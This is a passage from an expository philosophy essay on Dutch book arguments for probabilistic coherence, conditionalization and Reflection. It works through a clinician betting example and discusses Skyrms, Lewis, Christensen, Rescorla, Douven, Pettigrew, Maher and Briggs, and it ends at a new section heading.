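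In *Coherence* (1987), Skyrms thinks the critics have misread the premise. He distinguishes the physical aggregate of two bets, which pays out the goods from both, from the mathematical aggregate, a single arrangement whose utility in each outcome is the sum of the two bets' utilities in that outcome. A bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more than the combined value of separate bets on each, because the pair can breed. Additivity then fails for the physical aggregate but not for the mathematical one. Skyrms compares this to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which yields less than two quarts of fluid but doesn't refute any law of arithmetic.

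The argument for coherence needs only the mathematical aggregate, a single arrangement that can be described as the sum of two bets, so nobody has to place both. Skyrms then needs to assume that an arrangement yielding the same utility in every outcome is worth that utility, and that replacing one component of an aggregate with another of equal expected utility leaves the value of the whole unchanged. He expects persistent critics to challenge the second assumption.

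Packages of infinitely many bets are a harder case. Hájek reports an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth taking, whatever else she takes, but taking them all is a disaster. The book against the triplet has four bets, so this difficulty does not apply to it.

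### Why would a sure loss matter?

A person can refuse to bet, and there may be no bookmaker. Hájek compares the bare possibility of a Dutch book with the possibility of a painful death in Venice. People can rule out that death by never going to Venice, but its mere possibility is hardly a reason to stay away.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried in 1976 to rule out declining to bet by supposing that a person must post prices and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. Incoherent prices then look foolish. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case where someone must post a price for a $1 bet on a mathematical claim that is either provably true or provably false, with no idea which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 is open to a sure loss, so guessing $0 or $1 may be the better policy, even though the sensible credence is still somewhere in the middle. The best price to post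 when forced to bet can therefore differ from the credence that is reasonable to hold.

Even a willing bettor might profit from incoherence. If all four bets against the clinician are reversed, so that every purchase becomes a sale, the clinician gains $13.50 whatever happens. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". Since every incoherent set of fair prices allows a sure gain as well as a sure loss, one could argue, in parallel with the Dutch book argument, that people ought to be incoherent. Skyrms had made the related tactical point that a bookmaker does well to post incoherent odds if the only customer will always run the Dutch book backwards.

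Hájek repairs the argument by counting favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with a coherent credence of 0.2 in sickness and 0.8 in health would gladly pay 15 cents for a $1 ticket on sickness and 75 cents for a $1 ticket on health. Together the tickets cost 90 cents and return $1 whatever the patient's condition. Coherent people can therefore have sure gains, but they still can never have sure losses, for the same reason as with exactly fair bets. So coherence removes the chance of a sure loss without giving up the chance of a sure gain. This breaks the symmetry between the two arguments, though it doesn't answer someone who lives among generous bookmakers and would do better by staying incoherent.

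Some sure losses do not show irrationality. Before astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet, a sensible person could have sold, for 90 cents, a ticket paying $1 if they were the same. That ticket had to pay, since a planet cannot be distinct from itself. Mahtani gives an odder example in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. Charlotte has a credence of exactly 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. She will sell a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and a bookmaker who knows her credences knows that she will lose 20p.

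Mahtani's solution borrows from logic, where a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of the non-logical words makes them all true. She proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the sentences bet on. The meanings of words like "credence" and "London" can vary, but the structure of the sentences and the person's credences stay fixed. By this test, Charlotte's bet does not show incoherence, because on some readings of "credence" the sentence she bet on is false, so the ticket does not pay and she keeps the 80p. The person who doubted that the two stars were one also passes. The clinician fails because the four-bet book loses $13.50 in all four combinations of sick or healthy and black or not black, and reinterpreting "sick" and "black" can only move a patient from one combination to another.

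### One bet with two values

Just before he mentioned the sure loss in passing, Ramsey wrote that if someone's mental condition violated the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form" in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. Skyrms takes this dependence as the real point and the cunning bettor as a dramatic device. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency" and defines it as giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time.

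The faulty triplet has exactly this fault. Take the $100 conditional ticket on sickness given a black strip, bought for $75. Its results are the same as those of holding a $100 ticket on "sick and black" and owing $75 if the strip turns black:

| | Black, sick | Black, healthy | Not black |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 ticket on "sick and black" | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Owing $75 if black | −75 | −75 | 0 |
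| **Total, same as the conditional ticket** | **+25** | **−75** | **0** |

Under the first description, the clinician's posterior of 0.75 makes the purchase exactly fair, so it is worth $0. Under the second, the prior and likelihoods make the ticket on "sick and black" worth 0.18 × 100 = $18 and the expected debt 0.42 × 75 = $31.50, so the purchase is worth 18 − 31.50 = −$13.50. The four-bet book lets a bookmaker collect the difference. The clinician holds both valuations even if no bookmaker appears or the clinician refuses every bet. The possibility of a sure gain doesn't resolve the conflict either, since that gain would come from the same two valuations.

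Armendt allows that a divided mind may be a minor flaw, or one that a rich enough reward outweighs, and that someone who has it need not be crazy or blameworthy. Hájek doubts that "inconsistency" is the right word for every case. A person who values two logically equivalent descriptions differently may only have failed to notice that they are equivalent. In the clinic, a table with three columns is enough to show the equivalence. The divided-mind reading also leaves out some kinds of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, and who has one credence in one proposition, with no second value for it to conflict with. But the reading fits best in cases like the triplet of prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds.

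The argument still depends on the package principle. The −$13.50 is the sum of two values, $18 and −$31.50, and someone who denies that values add can accept both and still call the whole package fair. Hájek makes this point about Armendt's version in general. Those who reject the package principle deny that they are guilty of double-think.

The triplet supports an argument that avoids this problem because it doesn't add values together. Suppose the clinician can have one of two free tickets. The first pays $100 if the patient is sick and the strip turns black, and the second pays $100 if the patient is healthy and the strip turns black. Both are worthless if the strip doesn't turn black. If it does, the posterior makes sickness three times as likely as health, so the clinician should take the first ticket. But by the clinician's other numbers, supposing the patient is sick, $100 on a black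 strip is worth $90. The first ticket is therefore as good as $90 if the patient is sick, which is worth $18. By the same steps, the second ticket is as good as $30 if the patient is healthy, which is worth $24, so the clinician should take the second ticket. With prizes of different sizes, the same conflict arises for any triplet with positive credences that breaks Bayes' rule.

Here the clinician never holds two bets at once, so the examples of the bus fare and the sow and boar don't apply. The argument still relies on substitution, the principle that swapping part of a gamble for something of equal value leaves the gamble's value unchanged. Skyrms says that critics who doubt adding the values of bets can fall back on restricted principles like this one from utility theory, and that any more than superficial criticism of the Dutch book has to question utility theory itself. That seems right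 about the triplet. Someone can reject substitution, but they are then disputing the standard theory of choice under uncertainty rather than anything about bookmakers.

### A fault of belief or of valuation

Suppose the clinician does assign two different values to the same bet. David Christensen wrote in 1991 that if the Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who violated probability theory, violating it might be irrational in some sense, but not in the sense that matters. Conflicting valuations are better evidence of a flaw in the clinician's beliefs than torture would be, but the conflict may still lie in the clinician's preferences instead.

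Ramsey and de Finetti could ignore the difference because they defined credences by preferences. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, rejects that definition. He argues that philosophers who say a belief is partly constituted by its effects have no reason to count its effects on preferences but not its effects on other beliefs. The idea that people ought to be coherent already assumes that the links between beliefs can fail, so the link between a belief and a betting preference can fail too. He also imagines beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be a stretch to say the problem lay in the preferences it might have had.

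Christensen therefore replaces the definition with a norm. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at 2:1 odds as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, the person ought to judge it fair. If a person's credences sanction a set of odds, and anyone can work out in advance how to exploit those odds for a sure gain, then something is wrong with the odds and with the beliefs that sanction all of them. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a conclusive proof.

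Howson's version stays closer to logic. If a credence is the price a person thinks is fair, the clinician thinks four prices are fair at once. Prices that together lead to a certain loss cannot all be fair, so the clinician's opinions about them cannot all be true. This step relies on what Howson calls "a plausible additivity assumption," which is the package principle. Christensen objects that an opinion about a bet differs from a credence in sickness, and that a person could have the credence without the opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone may have credences but lack the concept of a fair bet.

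In 2004 Christensen tried to meet the packaging objection by starting with "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. Their incoherent credences sanction bets that are bound to lose, so he concluded that those credences are defective, and inferred that the same credences are defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books does not accept the inference, because credences sanction bets only together with preferences. The defect is therefore in the simple agent's combination of the two, and the same credences might be harmless with other preferences. The entry concludes that the Dutch book establishes a defect in how a person evaluates options, given idealizing assumptions about how credences and values connect, but does not prove that incoherent credences are irrational on their own.

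One can try to state the clinician's conflict without mentioning values. On the prior and likelihoods, a patient is more likely to be healthy with a black strip than sick with one, by 24 to 18. On the posterior, a patient is more likely to be sick with a black strip than healthy with one, by three to one. Christensen's beings without preferences could hold both of these contradictory opinions. But the posterior supports the second comparison only if a conditional credence of 0.75 commits a person to thinking "sick and black" three times as probable as "healthy and black". That is the ratio rule for conditional credences, which the argument was supposed to support. Someone who already accepts the rule needs no bets to see the mistake. For someone who doubts it, the choice between the two tickets gives an independent reason to accept it, at least for credences that guide choices. Christensen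 noted in 1996 that Joyce was working on a defence of coherence that scores credences by their accuracy and does not use preferences between bets.

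## Why a planned change of credence must follow the rule

The arguments so far cover only credences that the clinician holds together on Monday, not the move to a new credence on Tuesday, once the strip has turned black. The philosopher Ian Hacking drew attention to this gap in 1967 and gave the name "dynamic assumption" to the missing premise that people update by conditionalization. Ramsey had pointed to the same gap in his warning about conditional credences.

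Five years after Hacking's paper, the Princeton philosopher David Lewis defended the premise in a course handout. He thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission, and Lewis's own text, *Why conditionalize?*, came out in 1999. The argument is a Dutch book, with bets on two different days, against a person who plans in advance to change a credence in some way other than conditionalization.

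### Bets on two days

Suppose the clinician's Monday credences are coherent: 0.2 that the patient is sick, 0.42 that the strip will turn black, and 3/7 that the patient is sick if it does. The clinician also has an update plan, which is to adopt a credence of 0.75 in sickness if the strip turns black. A bookmaker who knows these numbers offers two bets on Monday and, if the strip turns black, a third on Tuesday:

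| The clinician... | Black, sick | Black, healthy | Not black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: sells $100 on sick given black, for $42.86 | −57.14 | +42.86 | 0 |
| Monday: buys $32.14 on black, for $13.50 | +18.64 | +18.64 | −13.50 |
| Tuesday, if black: buys $100 on sick, for $75 | +25.00 | −75.00 | no bet |
| **Total** | **−13.50** | **−13.50** | **−13.50** |

The clinician considers each bet fair when making it. But if the strip turns black, the clinician has sold a ticket for $42.86 and bought it back for $75, a loss of $32.14. The side ticket on black repays that $32.14, but the clinician loses its $13.50 price whether or not the strip turns black.

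The faulty triplet also led to a loss of $13.50 in the one-time book. In that book the clinician bought the conditional ticket for $75 and made three more trades at prices that came from the prior and the likelihoods. Those three trades add up to −$38.50 if the patient is sick and the strip black, +$61.50 if the patient is healthy and the strip black, and −$13.50 if the strip is not black. Lewis's two Monday tickets have the same results in all three cases. The Tuesday purchase, which happens only after a black strip, is equivalent to a conditional ticket bought for $75 on Monday. The only difference is that the $75 price comes from a stated conditional credence in the one-time book and from a plan in Lewis's.

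The earlier formula for the loss per dollar, P(E) × (q − q*), therefore covers both books, where q is now the planned credence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that fits the formula, someone has a conditional credence of 1/2, plans to move to 0.6, and gives the evidence a probability of 1/5. The loss is 1/5 × 0.1, or two cents on a $1 ticket.

If the planned credence is too low, the bookmaker reverses the bets. *Handout for Phil 4300*, from a philosophy course, gives a football example in which the person posting the odds loses. The odds-maker rates the Vikings' chance of winning the Super Bowl at 0.6 if they reach it, but announces that the figure will drop to 0.5 once they do. A bettor sells the odds-maker a $1 conditional ticket on the Vikings for 60 cents. If the Vikings reach the Super Bowl, the bettor then sells the odds-maker a $1 ticket against them for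 50 cents, so the odds-maker has paid $1.10 for tickets that are certain to return $1. A small side bet on the Vikings' reaching the Super Bowl makes the odds-maker lose whether or not they do. With the handout's side bet, the odds-maker loses 7 cents if they reach it and 3 cents if they do not. A slightly larger side bet would make the loss 5 cents either way.

The argument does not need conditional tickets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replaces the conditional ticket with two ordinary ones. For the clinician, these are a ticket worth $18 that pays $100 if the patient is sick and the strip turns black, and a ticket worth $24.86 that pays $42.86 if the strip does not turn black. Together they cost $42.86 and return that sum if the strip does not turn black, just like a conditional ticket with a refund. So the argument holds even if a critic doubts that the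 price of a conditional bet measures a conditional credence.

### A fault in the plan

The two-day book depends on a conflict between the clinician's Monday credences and the clinician's Monday plan. It does not imply that changing one's mind is a fault in itself. By Monday's credences, paying $75 for a $100 ticket on sickness whenever the strip turns black has an expected value of 0.42 × (42.86 − 75) = −$13.50, yet the clinician plans to regard that purchase as fair.

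Skyrms therefore applies the word "coherent" to today's fair prices paired with a rule for revising them, not to today's credences paired with a later day's. He thinks philosophers who looked only at the two sets of credences, including Hacking, were understandably sceptical. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, also formulates conditionalization as a rule for plans or dispositions to update, not directly for what a person ends up doing. A clinician who planned to move to 3/7 but panicked and moved to 0.75 has not broken this rule, and neither has a person with no plan.

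### What the book needs

Lewis's bets need a finite list of the things the clinician might learn. Each item must have a positive prior probability, and exactly one must turn out to be true. "Black" and "not black" make such a list. Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the requirement that the items exclude one another cannot be relaxed.

The propositions a person might learn must exclude each other, as a relative of the Monty Hall puzzle shows. Suppose exactly one of three patients, A, B and C, is sick, and on Monday a clinician has a credence of 1/3 in each. A colleague who has seen the results promises to name a healthy patient other than A on Tuesday. The clinician will then learn either "B is healthy" or "C is healthy", but both are true if A is sick. Conditional on either, the credence that A is sick is 1/2, so a clinician who plans to conditionalize on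 the one learned is certain to have a credence of 1/2 in A on Tuesday. A bookmaker can buy a $100 ticket on A from the clinician for $33.33 on Monday, sell it back for $50 on Tuesday, and keep $16.67. A clinician who stayed at 1/3 would avoid this loss. Conditionalizing also avoids it if the propositions are instead "the colleague names B" and "the colleague names C". These exclude each other, and if the colleague tosses a coin to choose between B and C when A is sick, the credence in A given either is still 1/3.

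The clinician must also learn the item with certainty. After a glance at the strip in poor light, the clinician might be only 90% sure that it is black. Lewis's plan does not cover such cases, for which Jeffrey devised a separate rule.

The bookmaker must know the clinician's plan beforehand to know whether to buy or sell on Monday, and the clinician must then follow it. Lewis's proof also does not cover someone who picks new credences at random, as Rescorla notes in his 2022 paper on the theorem.

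Finally, the two-day book requires the clinician to value money the same way on both days, in addition to the one-time book's requirement that the values of separate bets add up. Otherwise betting prices can change for reasons other than credence. Suppose the clinician conditionalizes correctly on Tuesday, reaching a credence of 3/7 in sickness, but has meanwhile agreed to pay for the patient's treatment. A dollar is now worth four times as much to the clinician if the patient is sick. The fair price x of a $1 ticket on sickness solves (3/7) × 4 × (1 − x) = (4/7) × x, so x = 0.75. The clinician loses the same $13.50 on the same three bets, even though the update plan has no fault.

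### Why people who plan to conditionalize are safe

Like the one-time book, Lewis's book needs a converse theorem. Skyrms supplied one in 1987 and restated it in the 1993 paper. If a person plans to conditionalize, a bookmaker can get any result of betting on two days by betting only on the first. Suppose the clinician plans to move to 3/7 after a black strip. A $100 ticket on sickness, bought for $42.86 on Tuesday after a black strip, gives the same results as a ticket conditional on a black strip, which the clinician also prices at $42.86 on Monday. Since the clinician's Monday prices are coherent, no set of Monday bets guarantees a loss, so no two-day scheme does either.

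Lewis's theorem and its converse together single out conditionalization, which Rescorla describes in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* as the only update rule that avoids a sure loss in Lewis's setting.

Patrick Maher objected in 1992 that a clinician with the bad plan would foresee the loss. Knowing that a black strip will lead to the $75 purchase, the clinician can decline Monday's bets. Skyrms replied that even if the clinician declines them, the bookmaker will still offer the $100 ticket for $75 if the strip turns black, and the clinician will buy it, by then thinking the price fair. By Monday's credences, that prospect is worth −$13.50, the same as the sure loss. If the bookmaker also pays the clinician a cent for every trade, accepting Monday's two bets earns two cents more than declining them, so by Monday's credences the clinician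 should accept them despite foreseeing the sure loss.

The bookmaker also has a good reason to still be there on Tuesday. A bookmaker who started with the same credences as the clinician and conditionalized would value the ticket at $42.86 on Tuesday and would sell it for $75. Maher's objection shows that the clinician would like to be able to refuse on Tuesday, but a clinician who could be counted on to refuse would not be following the plan.

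### When the clinician learns something false

Lewis's bets also guarantee a loss only if the clinician reads the strip correctly. Suppose the clinician becomes certain that the strip is black when it is not, and buys the $75 ticket. Monday's conditional ticket is called off, and the clinician has lost $13.50 on the side ticket. But if the patient is sick, the Tuesday ticket gains $25, and the clinician finishes $11.50 ahead.

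People often update on falsehoods by mistake. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, mentions a navigator who mismeasures the distance to a landmark and an astronomer who miscalculates a comet's velocity. We would like to say that some ways of updating on a falsehood are better than others. Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, proved that the Dutch book theorem still holds when the proposition updated on may be false.

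In Lewis's version, the bookmaker's Tuesday offer depends on what the clinician has learned. Pettigrew explains that in Rescorla's version the bookmaker makes one offer on Tuesday, which the person will accept whatever they have become certain of. In the clinic, that offer can be a conditional ticket. On Tuesday the bookmaker offers a $100 ticket on sickness given black for $75, with a refund if the strip is really not black. A clinician who is certain that the strip is black thinks the price is fair, because the planned credence is 0.75. A clinician who is certain that it is not black expects a refund and so has no objection. Either way the clinician buys the ticket, and the result is a loss of $13.50 in every case, as in the earlier table. The strip's true colour determines which bets stand. Somebody must eventually establish that colour, but the clinician can be wrong about it while the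 bets are open.

The bookmaker therefore has to know the clinician's plan but not what the clinician believes on Tuesday. Bas van Fraassen built a similar Dutch book against people who violate Reflection, the principle that present credence should match the credence one expects to hold later. Rescorla (2016) argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that van Fraassen's book, unlike the one for conditionalization, guarantees a loss only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the person's later credences.

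The 2023 paper extends the result to evidence with a prior probability of zero. Rescorla's earlier theorem covered such evidence only on the assumption that it was true. In these cases, the generalized rule gives the same protection but less specific guidance, because infinitely many update plans satisfy it.

### A bonus for good explanations

The faulty clinician was careless, but some philosophers depart from conditionalization on principle. They think a hypothesis deserves more credence than Bayes' rule gives it if it explains the evidence well. Van Fraassen described such a rule in 1989 and used Lewis's Dutch book against it. Igor Douven has since made the rule precise and defended it, and Pettigrew answers him in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* (2020).

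Pettigrew's main example is an urn with three balls, either two violet and one green or one violet and two green. A person who is about to draw one ball gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, so the prior odds are 1:1. The probability of drawing violet is 2/3 if the urn is mostly violet and 1/3 if it is mostly green, so the likelihood ratio for a violet ball is 2:1. Conditionalizing on a violet ball therefore gives "mostly violet" a credence of 2/3.

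Under the bonus rule, the person multiplies each prior by its likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires, then adds a fixed amount to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and then rescales so that the credences sum to 1. After a violet ball, the two products are 1/3 for "mostly violet" and 1/6 for "mostly green". A bonus of 1/6 for "mostly violet" raises its product to 1/2, so its credence after rescaling is 3/4. The posterior odds are therefore 3:1, but the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio are 2:1. After a green ball, the same rule gives "mostly green" a credence of 3/4.

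Douven applies the bonus to the total evidence, as he must, because a separate bonus for each draw would make the final credence depend on the order of the draws. Someone who drew violet, put the ball back and then drew green would end with a credence of 3/7 in "mostly violet", while someone who drew green first would end with 4/7. Conditionalization gives 1/2 in either order.

Lewis's book needs no side bet here, because the person plans to be overconfident whichever colour is drawn. Before the draw, the bookmaker buys two conditional tickets from the person for $66.67 each. One pays $100 on "mostly violet" given a violet ball, and the other pays $100 on "mostly green" given a green ball. After the draw, the bookmaker sells the matching ticket back for $75, so the person loses $8.33 on either colour.

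A Bayesian can still favor good explanations. Pettigrew tells of a night in childhood when he and a friend saw one more shadow leave a bathroom than they had seen go in. He concluded that they had missed the friend's mother going in, and the friend concluded that it was a ghost. They may have had different priors for ghosts, or different views of how likely a ghost would be to appear that way. Either difference is consistent with Bayes' rule. A preference for the better explanation can enter through the prior, as when someone starts out thinking an external world more plausible than a deceiver who imitates one, or through the likelihood, as in the urn example. The dispute is only about whether the better explanation should get extra credence beyond what the prior and likelihood give it.

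Douven's first reply is that the person can have the bonus and avoid the book by choosing different credences before the draw. There is always a starting point from which conditionalization leads to the same posteriors as the bonus rule. For the urn, one such starting point gives violet and green a credence of 1/2 each, and gives a violet ball a credence of 3/4 instead of 2/3 on the supposition that the urn is mostly violet. The likelihood ratio is then 3:1, and the triplet is coherent.

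But the person knows that two of the three balls in such an urn are violet. Pettigrew objects that the new credences violate the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that a credence should match a known chance. No other starting point avoids this. A bookmaker can no longer guarantee a loss, but can sell the person, for 75 cents each, $1 conditional tickets on violet given "mostly violet" and on green given "mostly green". Whichever urn it is, the ticket that isn't refunded has a 2/3 chance of winning, so the person loses about 8 cents on average. The objection is decisive for urns, where the chances fix the likelihoods. It has less force against the friend who believed in ghosts, since nobody knows the chance of a shadow given a ghost. In such cases the first reply succeeds, but its defender is then following Bayes' rule with unusual likelihoods.

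Douven also says that the person could see a loss coming and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers that for someone who maximizes expected utility, accepting that bet still looks better than refusing it, even after counting the bets already made.

### Does the bonus bring other benefits?

In his second reply, Douven accepts that exposure to a sure loss counts against a rule, but points out that the loss requires a very particular series of bets, which few people will ever face. The bonus rule might have other advantages that make up for it. He simulated an urn of ten balls, with eleven hypotheses about how many were violet and equal initial credence in each. For every possible mixture, he ran 1,000 simulations of 500 draws with replacement. He then found the draw on which each rule was most likely to first raise credence in the true hypothesis above 0.9. For every mixture, that draw came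 earlier under the bonus rule than under conditionalization. The same held when he required the credence to stay above 0.9 for the rest of the run.

Pettigrew doubts that this is much of an advantage. He imagines a rule under which a person ignores the first nine draws, becomes certain after the tenth that the urn's mixture matches the proportions drawn, and never changes their mind again. If this rule ever reaches the truth, it does so on the tenth draw. Conditionalization is much slower. Even if every ball in the urn is violet, it takes 22 draws to raise the credence in that hypothesis above 0.9. But with an evenly mixed urn, ten draws split five and five only about a quarter of the time, so the quick rule leaves its user certain of a falsehood about three quarters of the time. Douven's test measures how soon a rule gets things right, but not how bad its mistakes are.

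A theorem that Peter M. Brown published in 1976, building on earlier work by I. J. Good, takes both into account. Suppose the clinician must decide on Tuesday whether to treat the patient. Treating a sick patient gains 10 units of value, treating a healthy one loses 10, and doing nothing is worth 0, so treatment is worthwhile only if the clinician's credence that the patient is sick is above 0.5. After a black strip, a clinician who plans to move to 0.75 will treat, and one who plans to move to 3/7 will not. By Monday's credences, treating after a black strip is worth 0.18 × 10 − 0.24 × 10 = −0.6, so the conditionalizing plan, which moves to 3/7, is better.

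The same reasoning covers any decision. By Monday's credences, the best choice in the black cases depends on the ratio of sick to healthy cases among them, which is 18 to 24. A person who conditionalizes uses that same ratio to choose on Tuesday, so no other plan can have a higher expected value on Monday. A plan that would lead to a worse choice in some case with positive probability has a lower expected value. Pettigrew extends the theorem to a lifetime of evidence and decisions, provided that facing a particular decision gives the person no new information.

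This argument doesn't involve a bookmaker, so it answers Douven's complaint that the sure loss depends on a contrived situation. It also limits what his simulations could show. If the eleven mixtures are equally common, a person who uses the bonus rule cannot on average make better decisions than one who conditionalizes, because the expected value already includes any gain from reaching the truth sooner. If the mixtures are not equally common, the bonus rule might do better, but so might many other rules, and someone who knew which mixtures were common should have started with different priors. Douven also objects that people care about actual results, not expected ones. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a painkiller, where people go by expected pain because they care about actual pain and cannot know it in advance.

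Douven's remaining reply is that no number of practical considerations can establish a rule for belief, and that a critic of the bonus must find an epistemic fault in the resulting credences. Pettigrew answers that plans to conditionalize also do best on a measure of accuracy.

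## Cases where a later credence may depart from the rule

Lewis's two-day book works only against a clinician who has an update plan and will learn exactly one item from a fixed list with certainty. Treating the loss as a sign of irrationality also assumes that on Monday the clinician endorses their Tuesday credence. Any of these assumptions can fail. Some people have no plan, and others expect to become irrational or to forget things. Sometimes the evidence is uncertain, or a person's credence changes without their learning anything they could state.

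### People with no update plan

Van Fraassen used Lewis's Dutch book to argue against giving extra credence to good explanations, but he did not think that rationality requires people to conditionalize. On his view, the Dutch book shows that anyone who follows an update rule should conditionalize, but a bookmaker cannot exploit someone who follows no rule.

If the clinician has not decided what credence in sickness to hold after a black strip, the bookmaker can only guess on Monday whether to buy or sell the conditional ticket on sickness.

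A bookmaker who could foresee the clinician's actual credences would not have to guess, but then any change of mind would count as incoherent. Mahtani describes a person whose credence that the day's cricket will be cancelled rises from 1/2 in the morning to 3/4 by lunchtime, because storm clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who had known this in advance could have bought a £1 ticket on cancellation from that person for 50p and sold it back for 75p.

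The argument for conditionalization therefore needs a separate premise, which Gallow states explicitly, that ideally rational people follow some norm for revising their beliefs. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, see no reason to accept that this norm must be conditionalization. They point out that the price someone sets on Monday for a bet on sickness given a black strip has to fit their other Monday prices, but doesn't commit them to any price on Tuesday.

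Having no plan can still be a fault, because the expected-value argument does not depend on a bookmaker. In the treatment example, treating the patient after a black strip was worth −0.6 by Monday's credences. If the clinician has no plan, and there is an even chance that Tuesday's mood will push the credence above 0.5 after a black strip, the expected loss is 0.3. The clinician would do better to settle on 3/7 on Monday.

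In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) reports van Fraassen's idea that someone who thinks hard about new evidence may have an insight that nobody could have predicted, and so end up with a credence that differs from their earlier credence conditional on that evidence. Maher replies that if the person would trust such an insight, it is part of what they learned. Someone who works out that the square root of 289 is 17 has learned something without acquiring any new evidence, and it would be absurd to call the resulting change in credence irrational. Conditionalization applies to a person who learns E and nothing more, so it doesn't forbid this change.

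A mood is therefore a poor reason to depart from conditionalization, and following a trusted insight is not a departure. But an observer who knows only that the strip turned black and that the clinician's credence moved from 0.2 to 0.75 cannot tell whether a mood or an insight caused the change. The clinician also cannot plan for possibilities they have never considered, such as the strip turning green.

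### Credences that a person expects to hold but does not trust

A very similar two-day book supports Reflection. In its exact form, which van Fraassen defended in 1984, the principle says that for any proposition A and any number r,

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

Reflection is the principle that today's credence in A, on the supposition that tomorrow's credence in A will be r, should also be r. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the Dutch books for Reflection and for conditionalization in parallel. The bets are the same, except that "my later credence in A will be r" replaces the evidence E.

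Maher's example is a sober person who is sure that nobody can drive safely after ten drinks, but who also knows that ten drinks would make them sure that they could. They think there is an even chance that they will have ten drinks tonight. The bookmaker offers one bet now and a second if they get drunk, with these results in units of value:

| | Ten drinks, driving is safe | Ten drinks, driving is unsafe | No ten drinks |
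|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, taken sober | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Second bet, taken drunk | +1 | −3 | no bet |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

The person expects to gain half a unit from the first bet while sober and one unit from the second once drunk, but together the bets lose one unit in every case. Even so, the person is right, while sober, not to trust their drunken credence. If they were certain that they would have ten drinks, perhaps because someone would force them, Reflection would require them to be sure now that they could drive safely afterwards.

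Maher also describes a drug that makes people certain how a coin will land, without giving them any evidence about the coin. Suppose a bookmaker pays $1 for a correct call and charges $2 for a wrong one. Someone who obeyed Reflection would expect to win every time after taking the drug, and so ought to take it. In fact the drug leads them to bet on a random guess, and they lose an average of 50 cents per bet.

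Van Fraassen defended the principle by comparing a credence to a promise. He thought that a person who won't stand behind their own future credences lacks integrity, like someone who says "if I promised to marry you, I might not do it". Maher thinks such a person is more like someone who says that it would be foolish to make the promise. That speaker doesn't endorse the commitment now, but doesn't expect to break it either.

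Maher thinks the book fails because the sober person will foresee the second bet and decline the first. Skyrms replied to the same objection in Lewis's case that the bookmaker can offer the later bet anyway. If the same holds for the drinker, declining the first bet means losing 3 units with probability 1/2, an average loss of 1.5, while taking it means a certain loss of 1. The sober person should therefore take the first bet and accept the sure loss, to avoid risking the larger one. Since that choice is sensible, the sure loss can't show that the sober credences are at fault.

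In 1991, Christensen argued more broadly that a sure loss from bets at different times need not show irrationality. He imagined a drug that makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Two people can also face a sure loss between them. Suppose that one clinician knows only the clinic's figures and has a credence of 0.2 that a patient is sick, while another has examined the patient and has a credence of 0.5. A bookmaker can buy a $100 ticket on sickness from the first for $20 and sell it to the second for $50, so the two clinicians together are certain to lose $30, though neither is irrational. Christensen thinks that a person's earlier and later credences need to agree no more than two people's do.

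Briggs thinks this goes too far. People have to reason and plan over time, and if they do it well, their earlier and later selves fit together better than two strangers do. A requirement of coherence over time should let people change their minds but rule out policies for doing so that make no sense given their current beliefs.

Briggs keeps a weaker form of Reflection. It applies to people who are certain that they will conditionalize, and that the evidence they do it on will be true. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

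$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r - D$$

Here D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what the later evidence will support. If a clinician knows that a black strip always makes them panic and jump to a credence of 0.75, although it supports only 3/7 (about 0.43), then D = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. On the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be 0.75, today's credence should be 0.43, because a credence of 0.75 tomorrow is a sign that the strip will have turned black.

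The correction can also be small. In a case that Briggs adapts from Maher, a very persuasive magician will tell someone how a coin has landed. There is a 90% chance that the magician knows, and otherwise he guesses. The listener will become certain of whatever he reports, but should now give that report only a 0.95 probability of being true, since a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

In Maher's version of this case, it can be rational to bring about a credence that one does not trust. If the magician is right 90% of the time and the listener can then bet on the coin at the earlier stakes, listening is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents. Not listening is worth nothing, because no bet on the coin would be attractive. The listener will be overconfident but will still have useful information. Maher concludes that conditionalization is a sound policy when other things are equal, and proves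 that under this condition a shift that violates Reflection never has a higher expected value than one that satisfies it.

### Telling good two-day books from bad ones

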